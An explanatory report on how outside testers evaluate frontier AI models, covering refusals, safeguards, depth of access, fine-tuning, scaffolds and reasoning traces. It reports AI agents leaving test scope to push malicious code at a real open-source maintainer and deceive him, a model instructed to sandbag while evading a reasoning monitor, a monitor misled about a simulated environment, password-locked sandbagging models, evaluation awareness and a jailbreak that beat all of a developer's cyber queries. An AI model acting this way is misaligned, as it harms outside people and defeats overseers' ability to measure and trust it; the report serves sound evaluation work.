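Removing refusals does not stop a model from answering badly on purpose. Testers can see and count refusals, but they may miss deliberate wrong answers. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. The monitor caught nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment shows that it can hide underperformance, not that it tends to.

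### CAISI's mixed method

CAISI received two GPT-5.5 checkpoints. It used the launch checkpoint and switched to the reduced-refusal checkpoint when the launch checkpoint refused.

The score from such a method is *a* + *r* × *b*, where *b* is the success rate of the reduced-refusal version on the tasks that the launch version refused. If Astra had taken the laboratory test this way, and a reduced-refusal version had answered 12 of the 16 declined questions correctly, the score would have been 50 out of 60, or 83%. This is more informative than the range from 63% to 90% because testers would have measured performance on the refused questions instead of guessing it. Most of the answers would also have come from the version that the public will use.

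The mixed score estimates what the launch model could do if it stopped refusing. It does not describe any system available to ordinary users, who encounter the refusals. The estimate is valid only if the two checkpoints are equally capable. The more often the launch version refuses, the more the score reflects the other checkpoint, so it is hard to interpret unless the testers also publish the refusal rate.

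Refusals can be hard to recognise. A model may give a vague or partial answer for safety reasons, and a tester who mistakes it for an honest attempt will record a failure and never try the second checkpoint. If the model refuses partway through a long task, the testers have to decide whether the second checkpoint should start again or continue the unfinished work. Continuing uses fewer resources, but a success then can't be attributed to either version alone.

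These difficulties bear on CAISI's finding of no broad increase in biological ability from the helpful-only GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. The helpful-only model's score should contain few failures caused by caution. Any cautious answers from GPT-5.5 that CAISI did not recognise as refusals would lower its score and make an increase harder to see, though the effect may be tiny.

### When testers do not know which safeguards are on

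A failed attempt can mean that the model lacked the ability, that it refused, or that a classifier stopped it. A tester who believes the classifiers are off when one is still running may mistake blocked attempts for inability and judge the model safer than it is. Conversely, a tester who believes the public safeguards are on when they are off will report that ordinary users can get help they would be denied, which makes the product look less safe than it is. Either mistake can happen by accident, through one wrong setting on a test account.

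Testers can check whether the classifier is off by sending a harmless request that the developer has set it to block. If the model answers, the classifier is off. They can repeat this during the testing window in case a setting changes. The developer can also supply a log of every blocked request, which would let testers tell blocks from failures in each run. Testers with black-box access can send the harmless request themselves once the developer has set up the block, but they cannot produce the log.

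### The July 2026 incident

Testers usually remove safeguards so that they do not underestimate what a model can do. In UK AISI's cyber tests of July 2026, removing them revealed harmful conduct that nobody had asked for, and the developers worried that people would overinterpret it.

The 122 runs covered seven models and two simulated networks, all with the developers' cyber classifiers off. UK AISI had left internet access on so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 runs, an agent left the permitted scope and acted against real people or organisations, and UK AISI counted 19 such actions in total. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive its maintainer, who rejected the code. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

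The overall rate of 8% combines models with very different rates. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, according to the company's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11% to 35%. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their 44 combined runs.

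The models in these tests still had their trained behaviour, and the institute relied on it to keep them within bounds. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet, partly because the models "were not helpful-only variants", according to its technical report, quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Some task instructions also mistakenly ruled out the network that the intended solution required. In 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with these instructions, the model tried the forbidden route anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI also saw unsanctioned actions in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task, so faulty instructions do not explain all of them.

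UK AISI wrote that the test conditions did not match how companies offer these models to the public. It said it had no clear indication of similar activity outside testing and could not yet estimate how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. It still thought the behaviour deserved attention because it was "possible, sustained, and new". It also warned of harm from capable agents that work inside companies or with privileged access, where the public safeguards may not apply.

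OpenAI (2026) made this distinction more firmly in a statement on the same day. It said the reduced-safeguard configurations "did not reflect ordinary deployment" and noted that only two of the 19 actions involved its model.

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic initially called for a wider conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. Anthropic made its fullest statement about ordinary use in September, when it discussed four similar incidents in other tests. It thought such behaviour was unlikely when nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It also found that the classifiers on Fable 5, its generally available relative of Mythos 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. But it accepted that the models should have behaved properly without those classifiers, and that its pre-release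 tests had not indicated misalignment this severe.

The developers are right that the public versions have protections that these tests lacked. But the classifiers are separate from the model, and UK AISI had left the model's trained restraint in place, so the incident is evidence about that restraint, which is one of the safeguards customers depend on. Anthropic's results are mixed on how often the other safeguards would have caught the behaviour. Of the four incidents, one of its monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

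The phrase "ordinary deployment" also needs qualifying for Mythos 5. Anthropic offers the model by invitation to organisations doing defensive security work, through its Project Glasswing programme, and ships it without the classifiers built into Fable 5, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. UK AISI's set-up resembled these customers' set-up in that respect.

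UK AISI then tested whether the behaviour was a one-off. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) built 100 simulated hacking exercises and ran eight models through them, again with classifiers off. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Mythos 5.1, the next version of Anthropic's model, did so in 0.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

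GPT-5.5's clean record is less reassuring than it looks. When it did not go through with an attack, its reasoning showed that this was mainly because of a practical obstacle, whereas Mythos 5.1 and Astra mostly reasoned that the attack was harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5's lack of ability may therefore have hidden a willingness to attack, the reverse of a refusal hiding an ability.

Mythos 5.1's low rate is harder to explain. Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but Järviniemi and colleagues cannot rule out that the newer models behaved well because they suspected they were being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Astra correctly reasoned in 89% of runs that its tools' responses were fabricated, so its 32% rate may not carry over to real networks.

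The incident may also make tests without safeguards harder to arrange. OpenAI promised to review how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards and internet access. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards. UK AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. These responses are reasonable, but an agent that cannot download the tools a real attacker would use may score lower than it would with them.

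### Why both results are needed

Testing a model without safeguards helps to check a developer's claim that it is below a threshold, while testing it with safeguards helps to check the claim that they are sufficient. If testers publish only the result without safeguards, the developer can fairly object that no customer has that version, but readers who see only the result with safeguards may mistake a well-guarded model for a weak one.

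The result with safeguards can also go out of date sooner, because a developer can loosen a classifier after launch without changing the model, or an outsider may find a jailbreak. The result without safeguards would hold for as long as the weights stayed the same.

SecureBio's tests of Astra come close to a full set. They covered a pre-release checkpoint and a helpful-only one with the classifiers off, as well as two configurations with safeguards. If SecureBio also published the refusal rate, readers could convert between the three ways of scoring.

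Government testers are short of time, and they can avoid much of the work of testing everything twice by running the tasks without safeguards first, then repeating with safeguards only those that the model solved at least once. If it solved 12 of 60 tasks, they would have 12 to rerun, since safeguards are unlikely to help a model do something it could not do without them. This shortcut does not work for tests of conduct, because a model that causes no harm in one setting for lack of opportunity may cause it in another.

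## What each depth of access lets a tester find

The tests described so far relied on what a model writes in reply to prompts. With deeper access, testers can also read or change the numbers inside a model, which sometimes reveals abilities that prompting misses. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes what each depth of access includes.

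Black-box access is broader in their scheme than the name suggests. Testers may sample from several checkpoints and from a helpful-only model, switch classifiers on and off, and read the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

With grey-box access, testers may also see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to write each token, and some activations, the numbers passed between the model's layers. They may fine-tune the model on their own examples and see the scores that classifiers give each message. White-box access adds all the activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective the testers choose, and testing the classifiers separately from the model.

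Each technique can remove a particular kind of false negative.

| Technique | Depth | False negative it can remove |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a helpful-only model with classifiers off | Black-box | The model refused, or a classifier blocked it |
| Reading the chain of thought | Black-box | The model gave up or held back, and its reasoning shows why |
| Log-probabilities | Grey-box | The model gives the right answer too rarely for a small sample to show it |
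| Fine-tuning | Grey-box | The model has the ability, but none of the prompts brought it out |
| Reading activations | Some grey-box, all white-box | The model failed on purpose and left no sign in its text |
| Gradients | White-box | A successful prompt exists, but testers searching by hand did not find it |

### The three access levels

Charnock and colleagues define three access levels that combine the depth of access with the information testers receive and the time they have. Access Level 1 is black-box access with minimal information, such as the system prompt and a list of topics excluded from the training data. They think it might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk. Level 2 is grey-box access with more detail, including how the developer ran its own evaluations, and might suit a model that is much more capable than the last. Level 3 is white-box access with full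 internal reports, and might suit a step-change in capability when the decision to release depends on the results. All three levels assume at least 20 business days for testing.

The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promises outside evaluators but does not define. Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards in the code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They acknowledge that others may read the code differently. The levels do not bind UK AISI or CAISI, but they give a way to judge the access those bodies get. OpenAI's decision about whether Astra was below Critical fits the description of a Level 3 case well, because it determined which safeguards Astra needed before release.

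Charnock and colleagues also argue that the different kinds of access cannot replace one another. For example, testers with white-box access have a fair chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave differently. Testers with black-box access would find this very hard, even if the developer gave them the whole training dataset and a full description of how the model should behave. Documents from a company can therefore help testers with other problems, but they do not make up for a lack of deeper access.

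Deeper access can partly make up for a short testing window. Log-probabilities, for example, give more precise results from fewer samples. But testers usually need more time to make use of deeper access.

### Log-probabilities and the noise in a score

A language model writes one token at a time and usually picks each one partly by chance. A tester with black-box access sees which token came out, and a tester with log-probabilities also sees how likely it was. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) argues that seeing these probabilities reduces the variance of test results and avoids the need to run the same question many times. The paper relies on earlier statistical work and reports no experiment of its own, but the reasoning is easy to check.

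Suppose a test has *n* questions, and the model gets question *i* right with probability *p*ᵢ. If testers ask each question *K* times, the part of the score's variance that comes from sampling is

(1/*n*²) × Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*K*.

With 60 questions and a 70% chance of success on each, the score from a single run has a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points. Averaging ten runs reduces it to about 2 points. A tester who can read each question's success probability, *p*ᵢ, from the log-probabilities removes this noise in one run. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, since a different 60 might have been easier or harder.

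Log-probabilities help even more with rare answers. If a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, testers would need about 30,000 tries to be 95% sure of seeing it. With log-probabilities, they can calculate the answer's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, provided they already know which answer to look for.

Log-probabilities help much less with the models and tasks that matter most now. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and its chance of being right depends on which line of reasoning it follows. Testers would still have to sample many chains of thought, because log-probabilities would remove only the randomness in the final step. On a cyber range there is no single probability to read, because success depends on a long series of actions and on how the network responds. Log-probabilities help most with multiple-choice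 tests of biology knowledge and hardly at all with the ranges, where UK AISI makes only ten attempts per model.

### What fine-tuning recovers

The clearest evidence that testers find more with deeper access comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and used eight methods of "unlearning", which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, in this case biology that could help someone make a weapon. They saved versions at several stages and added one model from earlier work, for a total of 65. They then tried to recover the knowledge from each model.

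The researchers used eleven attacks. Five changed only the model's input text, and two of those used gradients to search for effective wording. The other six tampered with the model itself by altering its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly on a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous biology. The best model from each unlearning method scored between 24% and 32%, close to the 25% that guessing would give. The most successful text attack raised these scores only to between 27% and 39%. The most successful tampering attack brought seven of the eight models back to between 57% and 71%. The eighth reached only 36%, but its training had also impaired its ability to write fluently.

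A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that most of these models had lost the knowledge. For one method, the best text attack reached 38%, while tampering reached 71%, slightly above the original model's score.

On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best text attack. Team members from UK AISI also tried the institute's unpublished text attacks, which the rest of the team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat those on 60 of the models. It needed no more than 16 training steps and 128 examples. On six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points.

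Fine-tuning can teach a model new things as well as reveal what it already knows, but here the large gains in the unlearned models must have come mostly from knowledge that unlearning had hidden and not erased. The fine-tuning examples were biology papers or general text, and none were test questions. The same tampering attacks raised the score of the original model, which had not been through unlearning, only from 70% to 71%.

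The gradient-guided attacks on the text did not close the gap, although gradients are usually counted among the deepest forms of access. In this experiment, being able to change the model mattered more than being able to see inside it.

If the public can reach a model only through a company's website or programming interface, a fine-tuned score may overstate what users can get from it, because they cannot alter the weights. Che and colleagues think the score is still useful, just as engineers test a building under heavier loads than it should ever carry. In their data, adding tampering results to those of known text attacks improved predictions of how well the most effective text attack would work, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. When they repeated the study with nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, fine-tuning again tended to beat text attacks, but the sample was too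 small to show whether one predicted the other.

This is limited evidence about frontier models, because the researchers had deliberately hidden a body of knowledge in one small model and knew it was there to find. A frontier model that fails a hacking exercise may instead have needed better tools or more time, which a few steps of fine-tuning would not supply. Careless fine-tuning can also damage a model's general skills and so produce a new false negative. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit of many tampering attacks and defences, checks for this damage by measuring a model's general ability after each attack, as well as its willingness to help with harmful requests.

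### When a model fails on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is the hardest case for a tester who sees only outputs, because a strong model imitating a weak one produces the same text. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), by researchers from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well evaluators could tell the two apart.

One team prepared five altered open models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, sandbagged, meaning they performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a hidden password. Hofstätter and colleagues and others had used this approach before. The password let the researchers confirm that the models still had the ability. The other three models did not sandbag, though two of them had odd habits that might arouse suspicion, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to find the sandbaggers.

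In the first phase, the second team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and examine activations, but could not train the models. It classified one model out of five correctly. It wrongly accused all three honest models and recommended Cedar as the only one fit to deploy. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It classified two out of five correctly, slightly below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

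That score greatly understates how useful fine-tuning was. Training either sandbagger on a single correct example of the kind of task it was failing restored its full performance, which is how the second team caught Cedar. The team ran out of time before it could do the same with the hacking tasks on which Oak was underperforming. Later analysis suggested that fine-tuning on those tasks would probably have exposed Oak too.

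Training on an example also raised the scores of some honest models, which led to false accusations. This is a serious problem for a tester checking whether a model is deceptive, but less so for one checking whether it is below a capability threshold. The second tester needs the highest score the model can reach, regardless of why it scored lower before.

The type of training mattered as well. Training a model on examples from tasks where it was not sandbagging did not restore its performance on tasks where it was, and neither did training it to stop refusing. A helpful-only model may therefore still sandbag. Taylor and colleagues suggest that training a model not to refuse might even cause sandbagging by accident, if the model learns to give poor answers instead of refusing openly.

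Good examples are also hard to get for the most advanced models. In this experiment, a stronger model wrote the demonstrations. Testers of a new frontier model may have no stronger model available, so a human expert would have to write them. That is manageable for a question about a laboratory protocol but far harder for a cyber range such as The Last Ones. For an exploit at OpenAI's Critical level, the testers would first have to produce the exploit whose difficulty they were trying to measure.

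White-box methods gave mixed results. The second team trained linear probes, simple classifiers that look for a pattern in a model's activations, to detect deception. The probes worked much better than reading transcripts and correctly flagged a sandbagging model on many tasks. They also raised false alarms over the double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to rely on them. Charnock and colleagues expect white-box access to give the most accurate results, but here the most effective method was fine-tuning, which they classify as grey-box.

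The experiment used ten altered models, counting a practice round, and one team of testers, so its numbers are rough. The models also underperformed because researchers had trained them to, and a model that underperformed deliberately without such training might be harder to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes test models built to withhold what they know even after prompting and further training, because earlier password-locked models were too easy to unlock. Testers therefore cannot rule out a hidden ability even when they can fine-tune the model.

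### Models that notice the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested. Such a model may hold back a dangerous ability, or avoid misconduct only while it thinks someone is watching. Either way, the tester sees a good result and cannot tell from the output whether it would hold in ordinary use.

In Apollo Research's tests of a pre-release version of GPT-5.3 Codex, the model's reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 11.7% of samples. The figure was 17.3% for GPT-5.4 and 22.1% for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported in April 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, Apollo found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort, according to the trade publication Forkast. The Astra figure may not be comparable with the others, because a model that reasons for longer has more chances to mention a test.

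One of Apollo's tests of GPT-5.5 shows why the rates matter. Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50% on a set of questions, and it still scored 99.6%. It was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on any of a group of Apollo's tests. But in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to fail, its reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test, sometimes specifically one for sandbagging or deception. The figure was 0% when it had no reason to fail. Both an honest model and one that recognized the test would produce this result. Apollo said that the awareness made the result harder to interpret.

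These rates count only suspicions that a model writes down. A tester needs the full chain of thought to count them, and developers do not always provide it. When Souly and colleagues at UK AISI tested models for sabotage, they could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of GPT-5. Even full access might not be enough. OpenAI doubts that it could reliably catch covert sandbagging by GPT-6 Astra and wants auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

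Deeper access could help if probes found signs of suspicion in a model's activations that its text did not reveal. The false alarms in Taylor and colleagues' experiment suggest that such probes would need careful checking on each new model. Testers can also make their tests harder to recognise, which requires only black-box access. Souly and colleagues built simulated coding work that none of the models they tested could reliably tell apart from records of real use. Tests of dangerous abilities are harder to disguise, because a request to break into a network is suspicious in itself.

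### What UK AISI and CAISI have had

The experiments that compare depths of access all used open models, whose weights anyone can download, or versions of them that researchers had altered. The evidence on closed models is much more limited. Che and colleagues cite a 2023 study that got past the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 by fine-tuning it on as few as ten examples. But GPT-3.5 was far weaker than today's models, and the study concerned refusals, not hidden abilities. OpenAI's experiments on Astra support the claim that outputs and reasoning can mislead, but they do not show that an outside tester with deeper access would have done better.

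In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. Accounts of later tests do not suggest this changed for the two government bodies. In its account of how they tested GPT-5.5's abilities, OpenAI mentions only the two checkpoints each body received, not weights or fine-tuning. Those checkpoints count as black-box access, and so does testing with classifiers switched off, as UK AISI did in July.

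The institutes have had somewhat deeper access to safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of the safety classifiers, along with classifier scores, details of how the safeguards were built and lists of known weaknesses. This grey-box access helps testers attack the safeguards, but it does not help them find an ability hidden in the model.

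OpenAI has also sold ordinary customers fine-tuning and log-probabilities for some of its models, so government testers could have used those services too. But a public service is a poor substitute for a testing arrangement, because Charnock and colleagues' Level 2 calls for unfiltered fine-tuning. A company that sensibly blocks harmful training examples for its customers also blocks the ones a tester most needs.

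The published record may be incomplete, since CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified settings and neither institute publishes the full terms of its access. But if either had fine-tuned a closed frontier model before release, the result would have merited a mention in a system card, and the GPT-5.5 accounts contain no such mention. Unless the tester says otherwise, a finding that a closed model lacks an ability should therefore be read as showing only that prompts and scaffolds did not bring it out.

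The British institute seems to have the necessary skills, since its staff took part in both the tampering study and the sandbagging study. In those studies they had permission to change the weights, which they seem to lack with closed models.

### The security objection

Developers have good reasons to hesitate before giving testers deeper access. It could expose a frontier model's weights, which are among the most valuable things a company owns, to theft. It might also reveal how the company builds its models, and supervising outsiders takes up staff who are busy with a release.

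In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report from the London defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate how much each type of access contributes to each of these security risks. They base the ratings on workshops and interviews with 39 experts. A "high" rating means that an attack would be much harder without that type of access.

| Type of access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure |
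|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts and reading outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading weights and activations | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing weights, including fine-tuning | Medium | High | High | Medium |

The risk ratings do not rise steadily with depth of access. Even someone who can only send prompts could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, a technique called distillation. Permission to change a model has the highest overall risk in the report, but its theft risk ranks below that of permission to read the weights. This helps testers, because Che and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues found that fine-tuning recovered the most, and a developer can offer it without letting the weights leave its servers. The testers would send in examples, the developer's system would train a separate copy, and the testers would question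 that copy through the usual interface.

The best real example on the developers' side is the leak of Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 the company gave approved outside researchers the files for an early version, and the whole model, weights included, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that do not allow exports, and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a computer's hardware where a program can run without the computer's operators seeing inside. They also recommend hardware security keys, logs of every session, screening of evaluators, and credentials that expire automatically, since an account that stays open after a test is a risk at any depth of access.

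To protect a company's methods, Charnock and colleagues propose access on a need-to-know basis, connections limited to the agreed task, and contracts that forbid testers from using what they learn to build a competing model. Even light access can leak some information, and Charnock and colleagues cite researchers who worked out details of a model's internal dimensions from log-probabilities alone. Such leaks harm the company commercially, but much less than losing the weights would.

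The reply on staff time is weaker. Hurel and colleagues assign almost all the technical controls to the developer, so their proposals would give it more work at first. They hope that common standards will eventually save companies from negotiating every arrangement from scratch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to deal with testers, as companies in other industries do for audits, and consider Level 2 access "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. They are less confident about the tools for white-box access, some of which are still slow or awkward. Current secure enclaves, for instance, require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

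The RUSI report leaves the question open for government testers because it covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators. Google also supported the project, and the risk ratings come from expert opinion because companies disclose few incidents. Some of the controls should be easier for a government body to meet, since it can already vet its staff and has secure buildings. A company may also worry about a state having its model, not just a thief, and the report was not written to address that concern.

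Keeping everything on the developer's servers also creates a problem for testers. Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to keep secret. A developer that can see the test questions could train on them, deliberately or not, and later scores would mean little. Questions about weapons or cyberattacks may also contain information that a government cannot share. Fine-tuning makes the problem worse, because the method that worked against sandbagging needs a correct answer to a question like those in the test. A government tester would have to put a worked example of the kind of task it wanted to keep secret on the developer's system, where the company's staff could see it unless an enclave or similar tool hid it.

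## Relying on the developer's prompts, scaffolds and documents

Even testers with access to all of a model's weights need settings, materials and records that only its developer can supply, such as the system prompt used in the product and the developer's own test results. If any of these is missing or wrong, the testers' findings can change without anyone noticing.

| What testers need | What can go wrong | How the result changes |
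|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The model runs without the instructions it has in the product | The model may act less carefully than it does for customers, or more carefully |
| Tool and interface settings | Testers connect in a way that limits the model | The model looks less able |
| Scaffold | It loses track of earlier steps | The model looks less able, mostly on long tasks |
| Reasoning traces | Steps are missing or hard to read | Testers miss cheating, deliberate failure or suspicion of a test |
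| Internal results | The figures contain errors or leave something out | Testers lean on a wrong number |
| Harmful requests | The set covers only harms the developer has listed | The safeguards look stronger |

GPT-5.5's system prompt contains the rules for when the model must ask a user before taking a high-risk action on a computer. OpenAI puts them there partly so that it can change them quickly. Testers without those rules could misjudge how careful the product is. Even with the rules, testers need to record the date, because OpenAI could change them a week later.

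The interface can matter as much as the prompt. In Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces for Astra, the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time, according to OpenAI, so a hacking exercise run there would probably underestimate the model. Chat Completions also lacks OpenAI's misalignment monitor, which watches for agents acting outside their instructions. The monitor does run in another interface, Responses, but with some connection settings it cannot link a tester's requests into one run or pause the run automatically. Two testers could therefore use the same model under different safeguards.

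### How much the scaffold changes a score

A model's score can depend heavily on its scaffold. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with OpenAI's own on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules an AI agent has to work out, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* ("harness" means scaffold). ARC Prize, which runs the test, now plans to publish both results side by side.

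The 37-point gap may exist because the standard scaffold held Astra back or because OpenAI's scaffold did part of the task for it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes Astra inventing a compact notation for the games and building its own tools, and a scaffold could plausibly help or hinder both. Which explanation is right matters little when deciding whether a model has reached a capability threshold, because an attacker could use a good scaffold too. It does matter when comparing Astra with another company's model, which may not have had a scaffold designed for it.

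The games provide little evidence about dangerous abilities, but OpenAI has seen a similar effect on its cyber ranges. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 does better on them when the scaffold uses compaction, which preserves the relevant information as a run gets longer. Testing without compaction would understate what the model can do. Compaction probably matters most on tasks such as The Last Ones, where an agent has to remember what it found many steps earlier.

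Scaffolds can also affect how a model behaves. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, thinks the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of its tasks influence how often models cheat.

### The testers' scaffold or the developer's

The UK AI Security Institute writes its tests in Inspect, an open-source framework it created. Inspect includes tools for building scaffolds, holding long exchanges with a model and grading its answers. When the institute uses its own scaffold, it knows every instruction the model receives and can give the same instructions to models from different companies.

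Testers who use their own scaffold may have only days to adapt it to a new model, while the developer has worked with the model for months. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could break into a hardened browser, it used Codex at the highest reasoning effort, with web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the model working on parts of the problem). The model took 29 hours to produce its first working exploit. A government team running one agent for an afternoon would probably have recorded a failure.

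OpenAI now gives outside evaluators specific advice on how to bring out its models' full ability, and asks them to run at least a baseline in Codex. Using Codex tends to raise the models' measured ability, so the request doesn't seem like an attempt to make them look safe. The command-line version of Codex is open source, so testers can inspect and change it. But they cannot see advice that a developer leaves out, and a company that hopes to stay below a threshold has little reason to share its best techniques.

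Testers can reduce the problem by trying both scaffolds, but they should not simply report the higher score, because chance tends to inflate it. If a model has a 30% chance of success with either scaffold and testers make ten attempts with each, the higher score will average about 3.8 successes instead of 3. Testers can avoid this error by choosing the scaffold on practice tasks and then scoring the model on different ones, as UK AISI does when it tunes prompts.

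A fixed scaffold is better for comparing models. METR uses a small set of standard scaffolds, and when it enlarged its task suite and moved to Inspect, it retested earlier models under the new conditions. Otherwise, readers could have mistaken the effect of the move for progress in AI.

### Missing reasoning

Testers read a model's reasoning to find out why a run ended as it did. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, an automated review of the model's reasoning caught many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be failing on purpose, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

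When UK AISI tested Astra, it planned to monitor its cyber tests by reading the summaries of the model's reasoning that the interface returned. On long simulated cyber runs, up to 80% of those summaries were missing.

If four in five summaries are missing at random, and the model reveals in only one step that it is cheating or suspects a test, testers have a 20% chance of seeing it. If it does so in *k* steps, their chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.8ᵏ, which is 67% for five steps. The gaps may not be random, and the chance would be lower if summaries were missing more often at the most revealing steps. Missing summaries do not affect whether a model completed a range, but they make failed runs harder to explain and "no sign of cheating" a much weaker finding.

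UK AISI could read Astra's raw reasoning in some shorter tests. It understood most of the text, but Astra wrote in a more compressed style than earlier models and used more unclear phrases. UK AISI expected more context to explain some of them, such as the levels OpenAI uses to classify cyber requests. Testers may therefore need the developer's internal vocabulary as well as the reasoning.

OpenAI gives some outside evaluators reasoning traces when they need them to judge deception or sandbagging, and METR and Apollo Research have used this access since GPT-5. Testers can find missing reasoning early by making one long trial run and counting how many steps include it. If they publish that share of steps, readers can judge how far to trust a test that finds no problems.

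### Harmful requests written by the developer

To test safeguards, testers need requests that the safeguards should block. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave UK AISI a set of malicious cyber queries, and the institute's experts found a single attack that worked on all of them. The experts used Codex to build a custom scaffold that carried the attack from one turn to the next and applied it to each query.

UK AISI used OpenAI's own queries, so the company could hardly object that its safeguards were never meant to stop them. If every attack had failed, though, the same queries would have been weaker evidence that the safeguards worked. A developer can tune its safeguards on requests it wrote itself, and its list will leave out any harm it has not thought of.

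Results for biology suggest how much the choice of requests can matter. On OpenAI's test, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of "severe" requests and 97.0% of "dual use" requests, which cover work with both peaceful and harmful applications. On a different set of requests from SecureBio, Astra refused 82.9% of those that SecureBio thought it should refuse. OpenAI tested the model alone, whereas SecureBio tested a version with added safeguards, which should have raised the refusal rate.

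Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap. OpenAI accepts safe answers even if they are not refusals, while SecureBio counts only blocked requests and replies with no real substance. SecureBio has also noted that non-refusals can vary widely in risk. Even so, readers who saw only OpenAI's figures would think that almost nothing got through.

OpenAI supplied some of the prompts and marking guides for testing GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. Experts wrote other marking guides, which testers then matched to OpenAI's classification of biological risks. The experts bring in outside knowledge, but testers can still easily miss harms that the classification leaves out.

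Testers could use the developer's test requests alongside a private set of their own, and report two kinds of failure separately. The safeguard has failed if the model answers a request that the developer forbids. The policy is too loose if the model answers a dangerous request that the developer allows, and even a classifier that enforced the policy perfectly would not prevent this. Government testers are well placed to find the second kind of failure because they can draw on intelligence about what attackers want. For threats from inexperienced people, UK AISI has suggested taking prompts from recorded conversations between such users and AI systems.

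### Taking the developer's word

Testers need the developer's assurance about some things they cannot observe. For GPT-5, METR introduced an "assurance checklist", and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. The public report left out the checklist's exact wording. Lucas Sato, who commented on the report for METR, wrote that none of the redactions affected the report's conclusions.

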